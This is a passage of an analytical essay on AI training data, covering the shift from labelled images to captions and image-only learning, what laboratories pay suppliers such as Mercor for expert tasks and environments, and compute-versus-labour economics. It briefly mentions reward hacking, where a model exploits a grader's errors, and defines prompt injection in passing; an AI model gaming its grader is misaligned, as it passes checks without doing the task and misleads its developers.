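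The number of labels needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 100 in eight years. This comparison is close to the most demanding test for "just scaling", which is whether human effort per unit of capability falls. More computation was one reason for the drop, but better network designs and a better training objective also contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### CLIP and 400 million captions

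SimCLR's network could group pictures but not name them, and captions supply the names. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. One network encodes the picture and another the text.

CLIP's objective applies the same contrastive idea to picture-caption pairs. Three photographs and their three captions give nine possible pairings, of which three are correct. Training makes each photograph most similar to its own caption, and vice versa. CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, which give over a billion possible pairings. The researchers had first tried training the model to predict the caption word by word, but that version learned to recognise ImageNet's categories about 12 times more slowly.

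OpenAI didn't have to write the captions, but it chose them with some care. Radford and colleagues searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, mostly drawn from Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each so that common subjects wouldn't dominate. Existing public data had fewer usable captions than it appeared to. One collection of 100 million Flickr photographs shrank to 15 million when the researchers kept only those with English titles or descriptions in natural language, because many titles were camera file names.

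To classify an ImageNet picture, CLIP compares it with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by each of the 1,000 category names and picks the closest match. It reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. An earlier attempt at this approach, called zero-shot classification, had reached 11.5% with far less data and computation. Careful wording of the phrases added almost 5 percentage points to CLIP's accuracy.

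CLIP did badly at classifying satellite photographs, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, recognising German traffic signs and counting objects. It learned from captions on the internet, where people seldom caption images of tumours. Developers have since collected more captions and improved them. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) describes how ALIGN, a Google model, made up for noisy text by using over a billion image-text pairs, and how newer systems train on longer captions written by other models.

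### Images alone against captions

Researchers still did not know whether models needed captions at all. The main alternative to captions grew out of DINO, a 2021 method in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same picture. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student, so the method needs no labels. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that DINO reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a trained final layer, and that its attention maps traced the outlines of objects even though its training data included no outlines.

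In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO models on the same 2 billion web images, giving the captions only to CLIP. They then connected each model to a language model and tested it on questions about images. CLIP mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while the image-only DINO models kept improving and passed it on average at 5 billion. Fan and colleagues saw this as an echo of the bitter lesson. However, the makers of their dataset had selected images by their captions, so language still influenced the image-only models' training data.

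Meta's DINOv3 is the largest test of image-only training. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a model with about 7 billion parameters that scored 88.4% on ImageNet, just behind the 89.3% of the best caption-trained model they tested. It was well ahead of caption-trained models on tasks that depend on precise locations. In a test of matching points on an object photographed from different angles, DINOv3 matched 64.4% of the points, compared with 49.4% for the better of two caption-trained models. These models differed in size and training data, so the comparison is less controlled than Fan and colleagues' experiment.

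| Method | What it learned from | Images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Use of ImageNet's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT training, 2017 | Automatic labels | 300 million | 79.2% | Fine-tuning the whole network |
| SimCLR, 2020 | Altered copies of a picture | 1.3 million | 76.5% | Training the final layer |
| CLIP, 2021 | Captions | 400 million | 76.2% | Testing only |
| DINOv3, 2025 | Altered copies of a picture | 1.7 billion, plus smaller sets | 88.4% | Training the final layer |

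Models trained only on images can learn something about words. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of written words. For 60% of country names, the two largest DINOv3 models placed the capital among the ten most similar of 1,560 other words. A small CLIP model did slightly worse, and earlier image-only models almost never placed the capital in the top ten. The small CLIP model was still twice as good at finding synonyms, and Gjølbye and colleagues cite a controlled study in which captions improved the recognition of text and of closely related categories. DINOv3 presumably learned the relations between words from signs, packaging and maps in its training images, which carry text that people wrote for purposes other than training models.

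### What people still had to do

Training without labels still involved selecting the images. Meta began with 17 billion public Instagram pictures. An algorithm grouped them by appearance and took a balanced sample of 1.7 billion. The researchers added pictures resembling those in datasets they considered useful, along with several existing datasets, including ImageNet. In a shorter experiment, a model trained on this mixture identified plant and animal species with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy rose less, from 84.8% to 87.2%.

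One in ten of DINOv3's training batches contained only ImageNet pictures. The model didn't see their labels, but Mechanical Turk workers had chosen these pictures because each clearly showed a particular thing. Its "label-free" training still used some of the work they were paid to do from 2008 to 2010. The method that sorted the Instagram pictures relied on DINOv2, the previous model. DINOv2's own 142 million training images had been selected for their similarity to existing datasets.

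Choosing which images to train on can matter more than having captions. Fan and colleagues used another model to find the 1.3% of their images that contained charts, tables or documents. They then trained an image-only model on those alone, repeating them to keep the amount of training constant. Its score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, above the 36.1% of a CLIP model of the same size trained on everything. DataComp, a 2023 competition, tested data selection by fixing the training method and the computation while entrants chose which image-caption pairs to keep. A model trained on the pairs kept by the organisers' best filter reached 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 percentage points above OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size.

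Recent work has continued to reduce the amount of data used in training. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes LingBot-Vision, a model trained without labels on 161 million pictures selected from 2 billion. Its training used less than a third as many samples as DINOv3's. In these projects, developers choose data mostly by designing a rule that a computer applies, which takes far less labour than judging pictures one by one.

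Labels also remained necessary for testing. Researchers evaluated CLIP on more than 30 datasets, and they could tell that one phrase worked better than another only because people had recorded the right answers. These labelled datasets are small compared with the training data, but researchers use them to judge what counts as progress.

For some tasks, people and models shared the labelling. *LSUN* (2015) describes an early system that combined deep learning with Mechanical Turk workers, who answered questions such as "Is this a kitchen?" Meta's Segment Anything project (2023) took this approach much further, with a model that marks exactly which pixels belong to an object. At first, annotators clicked on objects and corrected the outlines the model suggested, and Meta retrained the model several times on the results. As the model improved, the time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14.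 In a second stage, the model drew the outlines it was confident about and annotators added the objects it had missed.

After about 10 million outlines, the model could work alone. The finished dataset has 1.1 billion outlines on 11 million pictures, and the model drew over 99% of the outlines without human help. *SIGMA* (2026) credits this dataset with enabling the model to handle new kinds of images from just a click or a box. For a successor that works on video, Meta's annotators cut their time per frame from about 38 seconds to 4.5. Human effort per label fell in both projects, but people can check an outline at a glance. A lawyer may need almost as long to check a model's contract as to write one, so the same method would save much less time.

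### By-products of professional work

Captions were cheap because people wrote them for their own reasons, and useful because each described the picture it came with. Language models already learn from text that people wrote for their own reasons during pretraining. Vision began with hand-made labels and moved to captions later, whereas language modelling began with free text and then added a great deal of paid expert work. This difference weakens the analogy between the two fields. Expert tasks may be more like the test sets and final-layer labels that vision researchers still need than the million training labels they learned to do without.

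In professional work, the closest equivalent to a captioned picture is a code repository with tests. It contains a starting state, often a description of the change somebody wanted, and tests that check the result. Programmers produced all of these to maintain their own software, and AI developers have turned such repositories into training environments.

Medicine also produces training data as a by-product of other work. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) describes one model trained on 15 million images and captions from scientific articles, and another trained on 100 million images from more than 100,000 diagnostic tissue slides that hospitals had made to treat patients. These data can teach a model what diseased tissue looks like, which was one of CLIP's weak points, but they don't by themselves provide a way to score advice to a patient.

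Usage logs could cover a wider range of work. If an accountant asks a model for a forecast and then corrects two formulas, the log contains the request, the model's attempt and an expert's correction made as part of the job. But logs come only from work that people already trust a model to attempt, and a user who keeps an answer may have missed a mistake. Confidentiality would also keep much of this material out of training.

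In other fields, work leaves records behind, but they are private or incomplete. A finished merger agreement doesn't show which drafts the lawyers rejected or why. OpenAI has tried to buy such records after the fact by asking contractors to upload old work files together with the manager's instructions. For advice given in a meeting, or a judgement whose result takes ten years to appear, there may be no usable record to buy.

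By-product data also has to be more accurate for RL than it was for vision. JFT was useful even with a fifth of its labels wrong, because random errors partly cancel out over 300 million images. In RL, a model can learn to exploit a grader's errors, which is known as reward hacking. A lab that builds graders from old professional files may therefore still need experts to check the graders, even if it no longer pays anyone to write the tasks.

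## Market evidence: what laboratories pay for expert data and environments

If AI progress needs ever more human input, as Sutton feared, the cost should show up in laboratories' budgets. Much of what they spend on this input goes to companies that recruit experts, supervise their work and sell the results. Most of these suppliers are private, so the available figures come from leaked documents, outside estimates and what the companies tell investors.

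### What the suppliers earn

Mercor, whose experts wrote the APEX-Agents tasks, is the best-documented supplier. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, based on the company's financial documents. That is 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue, or $560 million, came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were top customers.

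Gross revenue is everything customers pay Mercor, including the money it passes on to its expert contractors. They receive about two-thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. That would be about $410 million in those six months, leaving Mercor about $205 million for staff, computing, other costs and any profit.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If qualified people were becoming scarce, I would expect their share of revenue to rise, not fall.

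 That is only weak evidence of a plentiful supply, because Mercor may simply have raised its prices faster than its pay.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue grew from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, so the later figure implies roughly $250 million a month in the autumn, and Mercor's total for 2026 will be lower than $3 billion. In November, Mercor announced a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation (Foody 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). That valuation depends on what investors expect Mercor to earn in future, and the company expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model developers by 2030.

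Figures for Surge AI, which built the simulated computer-parts retailer, are older and less certain. Forbes put its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, according to *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025). *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025, but Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that Surge was earning closer to $1 billion a year.

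Mercor's growth probably overstates the growth of the whole market. Scale AI, once among the largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. After Meta bought a stake in Scale in 2025, several other laboratories mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to learn which data they valued. Some of their orders probably moved to Mercor and Surge.

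### The $500 million from China

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* attributes the figure to two entrepreneurs who told Forbes that they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is therefore a second-hand estimate, and it covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments.

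A lower Chinese estimate comes from Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which puts the country's core budget for high-end training data at one to two billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. Forbes's higher figure could include a lot of simpler labelling. Both estimates are small beside Mercor's current sales. Mercor evidently expects the Chinese market to grow, as it plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and win more customers there, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

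Purchase figures also leave out much of the work done in China. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in bayesiansapien (2026), found that laboratories there often thought the data on sale was poor and preferred to build their own. He also found that their researchers spent a meaningful part of their time making training environments. The salaries for that time are also spending on human input, but they don't appear in any supplier's revenue.

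### Expert data beside computation

The largest reported budget for environments is Anthropic's. In September 2025, The Information reported that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year (cited in Barber and Denain). Anthropic's actual spending may have been higher or lower.

Epoch AI has estimated Anthropic's costs for 2025 from projections that The Information obtained near the end of the year. Computation for research and development, including training, cost about $4.1 billion. Inference, or running finished models for customers, cost another $2.7 billion, and everything else cost $2.9 billion. Human data must have cost well under $2.9 billion, because that sum also covered pay for every employee.

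A billion dollars for environments would equal about 24% of what Anthropic spent on research computation in 2025. But most of the period under discussion fell in 2026, when the company was far larger. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which implies costs of about $15 billion that quarter. A quarter of the $1 billion under discussion, $250 million, is 1.7% of those costs. If two-thirds of the costs were for computation, spending on environments would equal 2.5% of spending on computation.

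Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computation in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. Mercor's sales to all model developers in the first half of the year equal about 6% of half that projected sum, even though OpenAI was only one of the customers.

| Spending on human work | Spending to compare it with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's discussed budget for environments, $1 billion | Anthropic's research computation in 2025, $4.1 billion | 24% |
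| A quarter of that budget, $250 million | All Anthropic's adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026, about $15 billion | 1.7% |
| Mercor's sales to model developers in the first half of 2026, $560 million | Half of OpenAI's projected research computation for 2026, $9.5 billion | 6% |
| Mercor's annualised revenue in October 2026, if 91% still came from model developers, $2.7 billion | OpenAI's projected research computation for 2026, $19 billion | 14% |

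None of these ratios compares one laboratory's spending on expert data and computation over the same period. The Mercor rows understate the relative cost of human input by leaving out Surge, smaller suppliers and work done inside the laboratories, but overstate it by comparing many customers' purchases with one customer's computation. Still, the errors would have to be very large, and all in the same direction, for expert data to cost as much as computation.

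Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown shows that MiniMax spent $142 million on research computation in the first nine months of 2025 and $86 million on everything other than computation and staff. Z.ai spent $183 million and $48 million on the same categories in the first half of that year. If data purchases fall under "everything other than computation and staff", they cost MiniMax at most 61% as much as its research computation and Z.ai at most 26%. The actual percentages were presumably much lower, since that category also includes costs such as marketing and offices.

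Anthropic filed its own S-1 prospectus in October 2026. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from it include compute commitments of roughly $800 billion but nothing about human data. The filing may still report spending on human data separately, but if it does, Mowshowitz, who read it closely, did not find the amount important enough to include.

### Why some comparisons make data look dearer

Two well-known comparisons reach the opposite result. In 2025 the computer scientist Daniel Kang argued that human data probably costs about three times as much as the computation used to train leading models. He compared the revenue of labelling companies with the cost of the models' final training runs.

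How spending on human data compares with spending on computation depends heavily on whether only final training runs are counted. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on human data and $4 billion on research computation, including $300 million for the final run of its main model. Human data costs 3.3 times as much as the final run but only a quarter as much as all the research computation. The other $3.7 billion paid for experiments, failed runs and other models. A year of spending on experts also includes data for other models and failures, such as tasks that turned out to be useless, so a fair comparison has to count false starts on both sides or on neither.

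Kang's denominator suits the narrower question of how much it would cost another company to train a similar model once somebody had worked out how. Even for that question, the data figure should be the cost of the tasks and answers used in that model, not a supplier's annual revenue.

Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, also in 2025, studied 64 language models and estimated that paying people to write all of each model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. As a rough illustration, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words. At 1,000 words an hour and $10 an hour, writing them would cost about $110 billion.

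DeepSeek paid far less than Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, because people had already written the text for other reasons. The estimate is relevant to their argument that developers should pay the writers, and it shows how much human work pretraining depends on. But we can't use it to work out what laboratories spend, or whether they would need to buy more writing to improve the next model.

### Prices for tasks and replicas

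Barber and Denain's interviews are the best public source on what individual tasks cost. They interviewed nine people on calls and nine in writing, and four others reviewed the findings. The 18 interviewees worked at companies that build environments, at leading laboratories and at newer laboratories. They are anonymous and many of them sell environments, so the interviews are a good guide to the range of prices and common complaints but a poor guide to average prices.

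Several interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Very complex programming tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and one researcher had seen several worth $300,000 to $500,000.

The simulated software has a separate price. Kourabi and Patel reported that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a browser. At that price, three hundred copies would cost $6 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the office chat application, can cost about $300,000.

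A single replica can support hundreds of tasks. If a laboratory ran 300 tasks on a $20,000 website, the software would cost about $67 per task, much less than even a cheap task. With the same number of tasks, the Slack replica would cost $1,000 per task, similar to the price of the task itself. Laboratories can also reuse a replica to train later models without repeating the human work that went into it.

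Two founders independently estimated that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. A supplier can spread the cost of its experts' work across several laboratories, but a laboratory that wants an advantage over its rivals has to pay the whole cost itself. Some of the spending on environments therefore pays for keeping them from competitors, so two laboratories could pay very different amounts for the same hours of human work.

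Chinese prices are similar. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports offers of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of what a user did in an application. A full record of someone completing a complex office task can sell for about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). One founder of a profitable application was tempted to sell such records, a by-product of ordinary work, after learning what model developers would pay.

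Mercor reported that after training on 1,928 specialist-written tasks, an open Chinese model passed 27.3% of a separate set of 480 tasks on its first attempt, up from 16.1%, according to EconoTimes. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. That is a substantial gain for a sum many companies could afford, but Mercor sells such tasks, and the estimate leaves out the cost of computation.

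Competition may bring prices down. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers, and Kourabi and Patel believed it wanted many so that environments would become a cheap, standard product. The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* points out that suppliers seem to have no lasting advantage over one another. OpenAI was building its own team of experts, which would let it avoid paying suppliers' profit margins.

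### What the human work consists of

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a worker it calls Katya, who joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people invented questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it. Her next job was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

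The advertisement that first led her to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. If contractors receive two-thirds of the price of a task, a $200 task pays for about three hours of work at that rate, and a $2,000 task pays for about 30. Doctors and lawyers presumably charge more, so the same money pays for fewer hours of their work.

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that was true throughout the first half of 2026, they earned an average of about $525 a week, which is less than 12 hours' work at $45 an hour. Most must be working part-time or on short projects like Katya's. A supplier can expand such a workforce quickly, and Barber and Denain's interviewees did not think finding experts was the main difficulty.

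They thought the difficulty was quality control. One founder said the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of producing enough high-quality tasks. Managers have to motivate contractors, confirm that they have the expertise they claim, and stop them from handing the work to a language model. One laboratory researcher said good managers for this work were hard to find. So a laboratory with twice the budget can probably hire twice as many experts, but it may not get twice as many useful tasks.

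Much of the remaining labour goes into protecting graders against reward hacking and matching tasks to the model's ability. Replica websites also need checking. One researcher complained that many suppliers have a model generate websites that are full of bugs and useless for training.

This work is closer to setting goals than to supplying solutions. Someone who closes a gap in a grader rules out a way to pass without doing the task, but doesn't show the model how to do it. Katya's ideal answers, however, were solutions, and her lists of criteria probably contained much of those answers. Spending figures don't separate the two kinds of work, so we can't use them to work out how much of the market is hand-engineering.

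Even careful checking leaves many faults. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose problems people had already screened, after it audited 138 of them and found serious faults in 59.4%. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole test was probably lower. If a grader with such faults were used in training, it would also reject correct solutions, and the model would learn to avoid them.

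Suppliers use models for some of their own work. Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries. Those salaries can't include contractors' pay, because contractors receive two-thirds of revenue, and three times that would be twice the company's revenue. The comparison therefore doesn't show that machines now do most of the work behind expert data.

The same figures give a rough limit on Mercor's inference spending. If Mercor pays for inference and salaries out of the third of its revenue that contractors don't receive, inference can take at most a quarter of revenue, and contractors receive at least 2.7 times as much as Mercor spends on inference. The ratio could be lower if the company is covering losses with investors' money, but on any plausible reading it still spends mainly on people.

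### Whether the spending makes a difference

Many of the people who describe expert data as essential stand to gain from that belief. Foody said in his announcement that AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it. Mercor sells that expertise and was raising money at the time. Interests also overlap within the trade. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, a builder of environments, after Mercor's chief executive had invested in it.

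Suppliers' revenue also includes work that isn't used to train models. Laboratories buy tasks to test their models, and some of Mercor's customers are banks and other companies that want to know how well a model does their work. Most requests for environments are for training, but the proportion may be quite different for ratings and rubrics.

Expert data can be indispensable even when laboratories spend relatively little on it. A laboratory might spend 3% as much on experts as on computation and still need them to train a good model for tax work. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* calls expert datasets one large reason models keep improving, and Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from Surge played a huge part in the progress of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. These claims may be right, but the size of the purchases can't confirm them, and the developers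 of those two models changed other things at the same time.

Buyers can test whether a supplier's data helps by training one version of a model with it and another without it. Z Finance reports that Chinese laboratories now run these comparisons, called ablations, on one supplier after another and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help. Poor-quality data gave them good reason to start. In one pattern that Z Finance describes, an order worth five million yuan passed through several layers of subcontractors until the work paid only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was carefully made, and the other 95% was padding.

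Because of such padding, revenue overstates how much useful human work laboratories receive. But a laboratory that runs these tests and then orders again has probably seen its model improve, so its repeat order is better evidence of useful work than any supplier's sales figures.

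## Economic reasoning: how expert labour and compute differ as inputs

Whether a laboratory could manage with less expert data depends on how expert labour and compute each behave as the laboratory buys more of them, and on how far extra compute can replace human work. There are good rough answers to the first question, but the second is still open.

### Price, supply and reuse

Computation gets cheaper per operation, while an hour of a lawyer's time does not. Whitfill and Wu (2025) found in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that computation became dramatically cheaper relative to staff pay at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the same money buys ten times more computation every five years, as Chung said, then hiring a lawyer at the same fee five years later means giving up ten times as much computation. Laboratories therefore have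 a growing reason to look for methods that use more computation and fewer people.

The cost of a finished task can still fall, because experts can get more done in an hour. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar argument in an August 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*). He thinks training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build and use large amounts of AI labour to build them.

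Patel thought computation was easier to scale up than data, and at least some suppliers agree. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. He told the AI news publication Transformer, for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that this work needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and that there are only so many top ones to hire. Barber and Denain's interviewees, by contrast, did not find experts hard to recruit. Both could be right, since there are far more competent accountants than leading specialists in a new kind of attack. But if models keep improving, laboratories will need rarer experts, and the shortage McIntyre described could spread to other fields.

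Human work also costs more to manage than compute, because the tasks experts write need constant quality control, while every chip of a given type does the same arithmetic. A laboratory that doubles its task-writers also has to double its reviewers and keep them consistent with one another. McIntyre warned that anyone who tries to grow too quickly will "just produce slop".

Human work has one large advantage over computation: it lasts. A laboratory can use an hour of computation only once, but anyone can copy a finished environment at almost no cost and train on it again. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes a test of this in which models trained on subsets of a set of mathematics problems. The subsets had the same mix of difficulty, and smaller ones were repeated more often so that the total amount of training stayed the same. As long as the repetition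 was moderate, performance depended mainly on the total number of training steps and much less on the number of distinct problems. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that repeating text also helps in pretraining, but with diminishing returns.

Tasks also become less useful as models master them. A laboratory that buys 10,000 tasks a year and can keep using all of them has 100,000 after ten years. If half of its tasks become too easy every year, its usable stock never exceeds 20,000, and it has to keep paying experts to maintain it. Chips become outdated too, but an old chip can still do the same calculations, while a task the model always passes provides no training signal under GRPO.

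### How much computation each task absorbs

The best-known argument for expensive tasks starts from the computation that a laboratory spends training on each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost for Mechanize, a company that builds environments for coding models. They assumed that one attempt at a task would soon take 500,000 tokens, that a model would make 64 attempts, and that a million tokens cost $15:

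500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

AI labs usually train on a task several times, in experiments as well as in final runs. A task used five times costs $2,400 in compute in total.

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. At the time, an attempt at a difficult coding task took about 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had observed that attempts were getting five times longer each year. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five uses, which matches the post's advice that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient.

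Expensive tasks are easier to justify when the computation used on each task is also expensive. Suppose a poor task costs $100 and a good one $1,000, and each uses $2,400 of computation. The laboratory then spends a total of $2,500 on the poor task and $3,400 on the good one, so the good task is the better purchase if it improves the model at least 36% more. If each task used only $24 of computation, the totals would be $124 and $1,024, and the good task would have to improve the model about eight times as much.

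The $15 price is a high estimate of what the computation costs. Erdil and colleagues used the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, because a laboratory that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell their output. But the laboratory only loses money this way if customers would have bought that output. If the computation costs a third as much, each task uses $800 of it, and the good task in the example has to be twice as useful as the poor one.

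Mechanize sells the kind of task this argument recommends, and the post ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Roughly halfway through that year, the usual price was still $200 to $2,000.

Google's interest in Mechanize is better evidence that laboratories value this work. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) relayed a report that Google was negotiating to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff. In September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring. Patel cited the deal in the debate as a sign of what good expert data is worth, but the money was for staff and technology, not just tasks, and 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026)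 lists him among Mechanize's investors.

Greenblatt's own estimate of the compute cost is lower. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he guessed that a long attempt at a hard coding task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize assumes 64 attempts per use and five uses, or 320 attempts, which is within his range. The estimates therefore differ over the cost of a single attempt, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. A commenter on the Redwood Research post suggested about 10,000 attempts, based on 100 training steps of 100 attempts each, but that seems to count the attempts at every task in a training run.

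Greenblatt still thought laboratories could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the computation to train on it, give or take a factor of ten. He calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. Experts can often make many similar environments in one batch, so even a $100 environment could draw on a lot of work.

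### Better environments and the trend

Greenblatt doubted some observers' prediction that ability would jump suddenly once laboratories replaced their poor environments with good ones. He argued that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so a forecast that extends the trend already includes further improvements in environments. In his view, steady progress consists of many hard-won advances and would slow without them. Moving extra staff onto environments would also take them away from other projects that were probably almost as useful.

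Greenblatt later wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that several new models had beaten his expectations, and that he now thought progress would be faster in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

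This doesn't show that he was wrong about environments. Some of the acceleration came before his forecast, and he had already accepted that reasoning models probably pushed progress above the trend in 2025. His main reasons for expecting a faster 2026 included more training compute and better software for running models on long jobs, but not better environments. Reasoning models learn through RL, so environments presumably contributed, but neither source measures how much.

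### The elasticity of substitution

In the debate, Greenblatt estimated that laboratories spend 10 or 20 times as much on computation as on data, and took this as a sign that data was not the main driver of progress. Patel replied that oil accounts for about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would come to a halt without it. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that a cheap input can't be essential. But laboratories need to know what happens with slightly more or less expert data, rather than with none at all.

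Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to expert labour, and a laboratory responds by using 2% more computation per hour of expert labour, σ is 2. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

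Whitfill and Wu used a standard formula in which σ stays constant. With equal weights for computation C and human input H, it is

output = [½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2CH/(C+H). As σ approaches 1, it approaches the square root of CH. All the versions in the table give an output of 1 when C and H are both 1.

| σ | Output | C = 100, H = 1 | C = 100, H = 10 |
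|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The smaller of C and H | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2CH/(C+H) | 1.98 | 18.2 |
| 1 | √(CH) | 10 | 31.6 |
| 2 | [(√C + √H)/2]² | 30.3 | 43.3 |

If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in computation raises output from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of computation can raise it above 2 without more human input. Increasing human input tenfold as well raises output to 18.2. If σ is 1, the same hundredfold increase in computation raises output to 10 without any more human input. The units are arbitrary, so an output of 10 doesn't mean a model that is ten times as good, but the example shows how much the results depend on σ, and nobody knows its value.

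Pretraining gives some reason to suspect that expert labour and compute are complements. In scaling laws, the equations researchers use to predict a model's error, the size of the model and the amount of data enter as separate terms that are added together (Dwarkesh Podcast site, June 2026). A larger model reduces only its own term, so the error due to limited data remains however large the model gets. But these laws describe ordinary text, and a few thousand expert-written tasks may behave quite differently.

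Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for computation and the labour of AI companies' own staff, which is a different human input from expert data. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got a σ of 2.58 when they counted raw computation. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, σ was about zero. The results differ because computation became cheaper relative to pay, while the growing size of the best models made each large experiment more expensive. Whitfill and Wu could not determine which version was right. They also had to assume that every company divided its computation between research and training in the same proportion every year.

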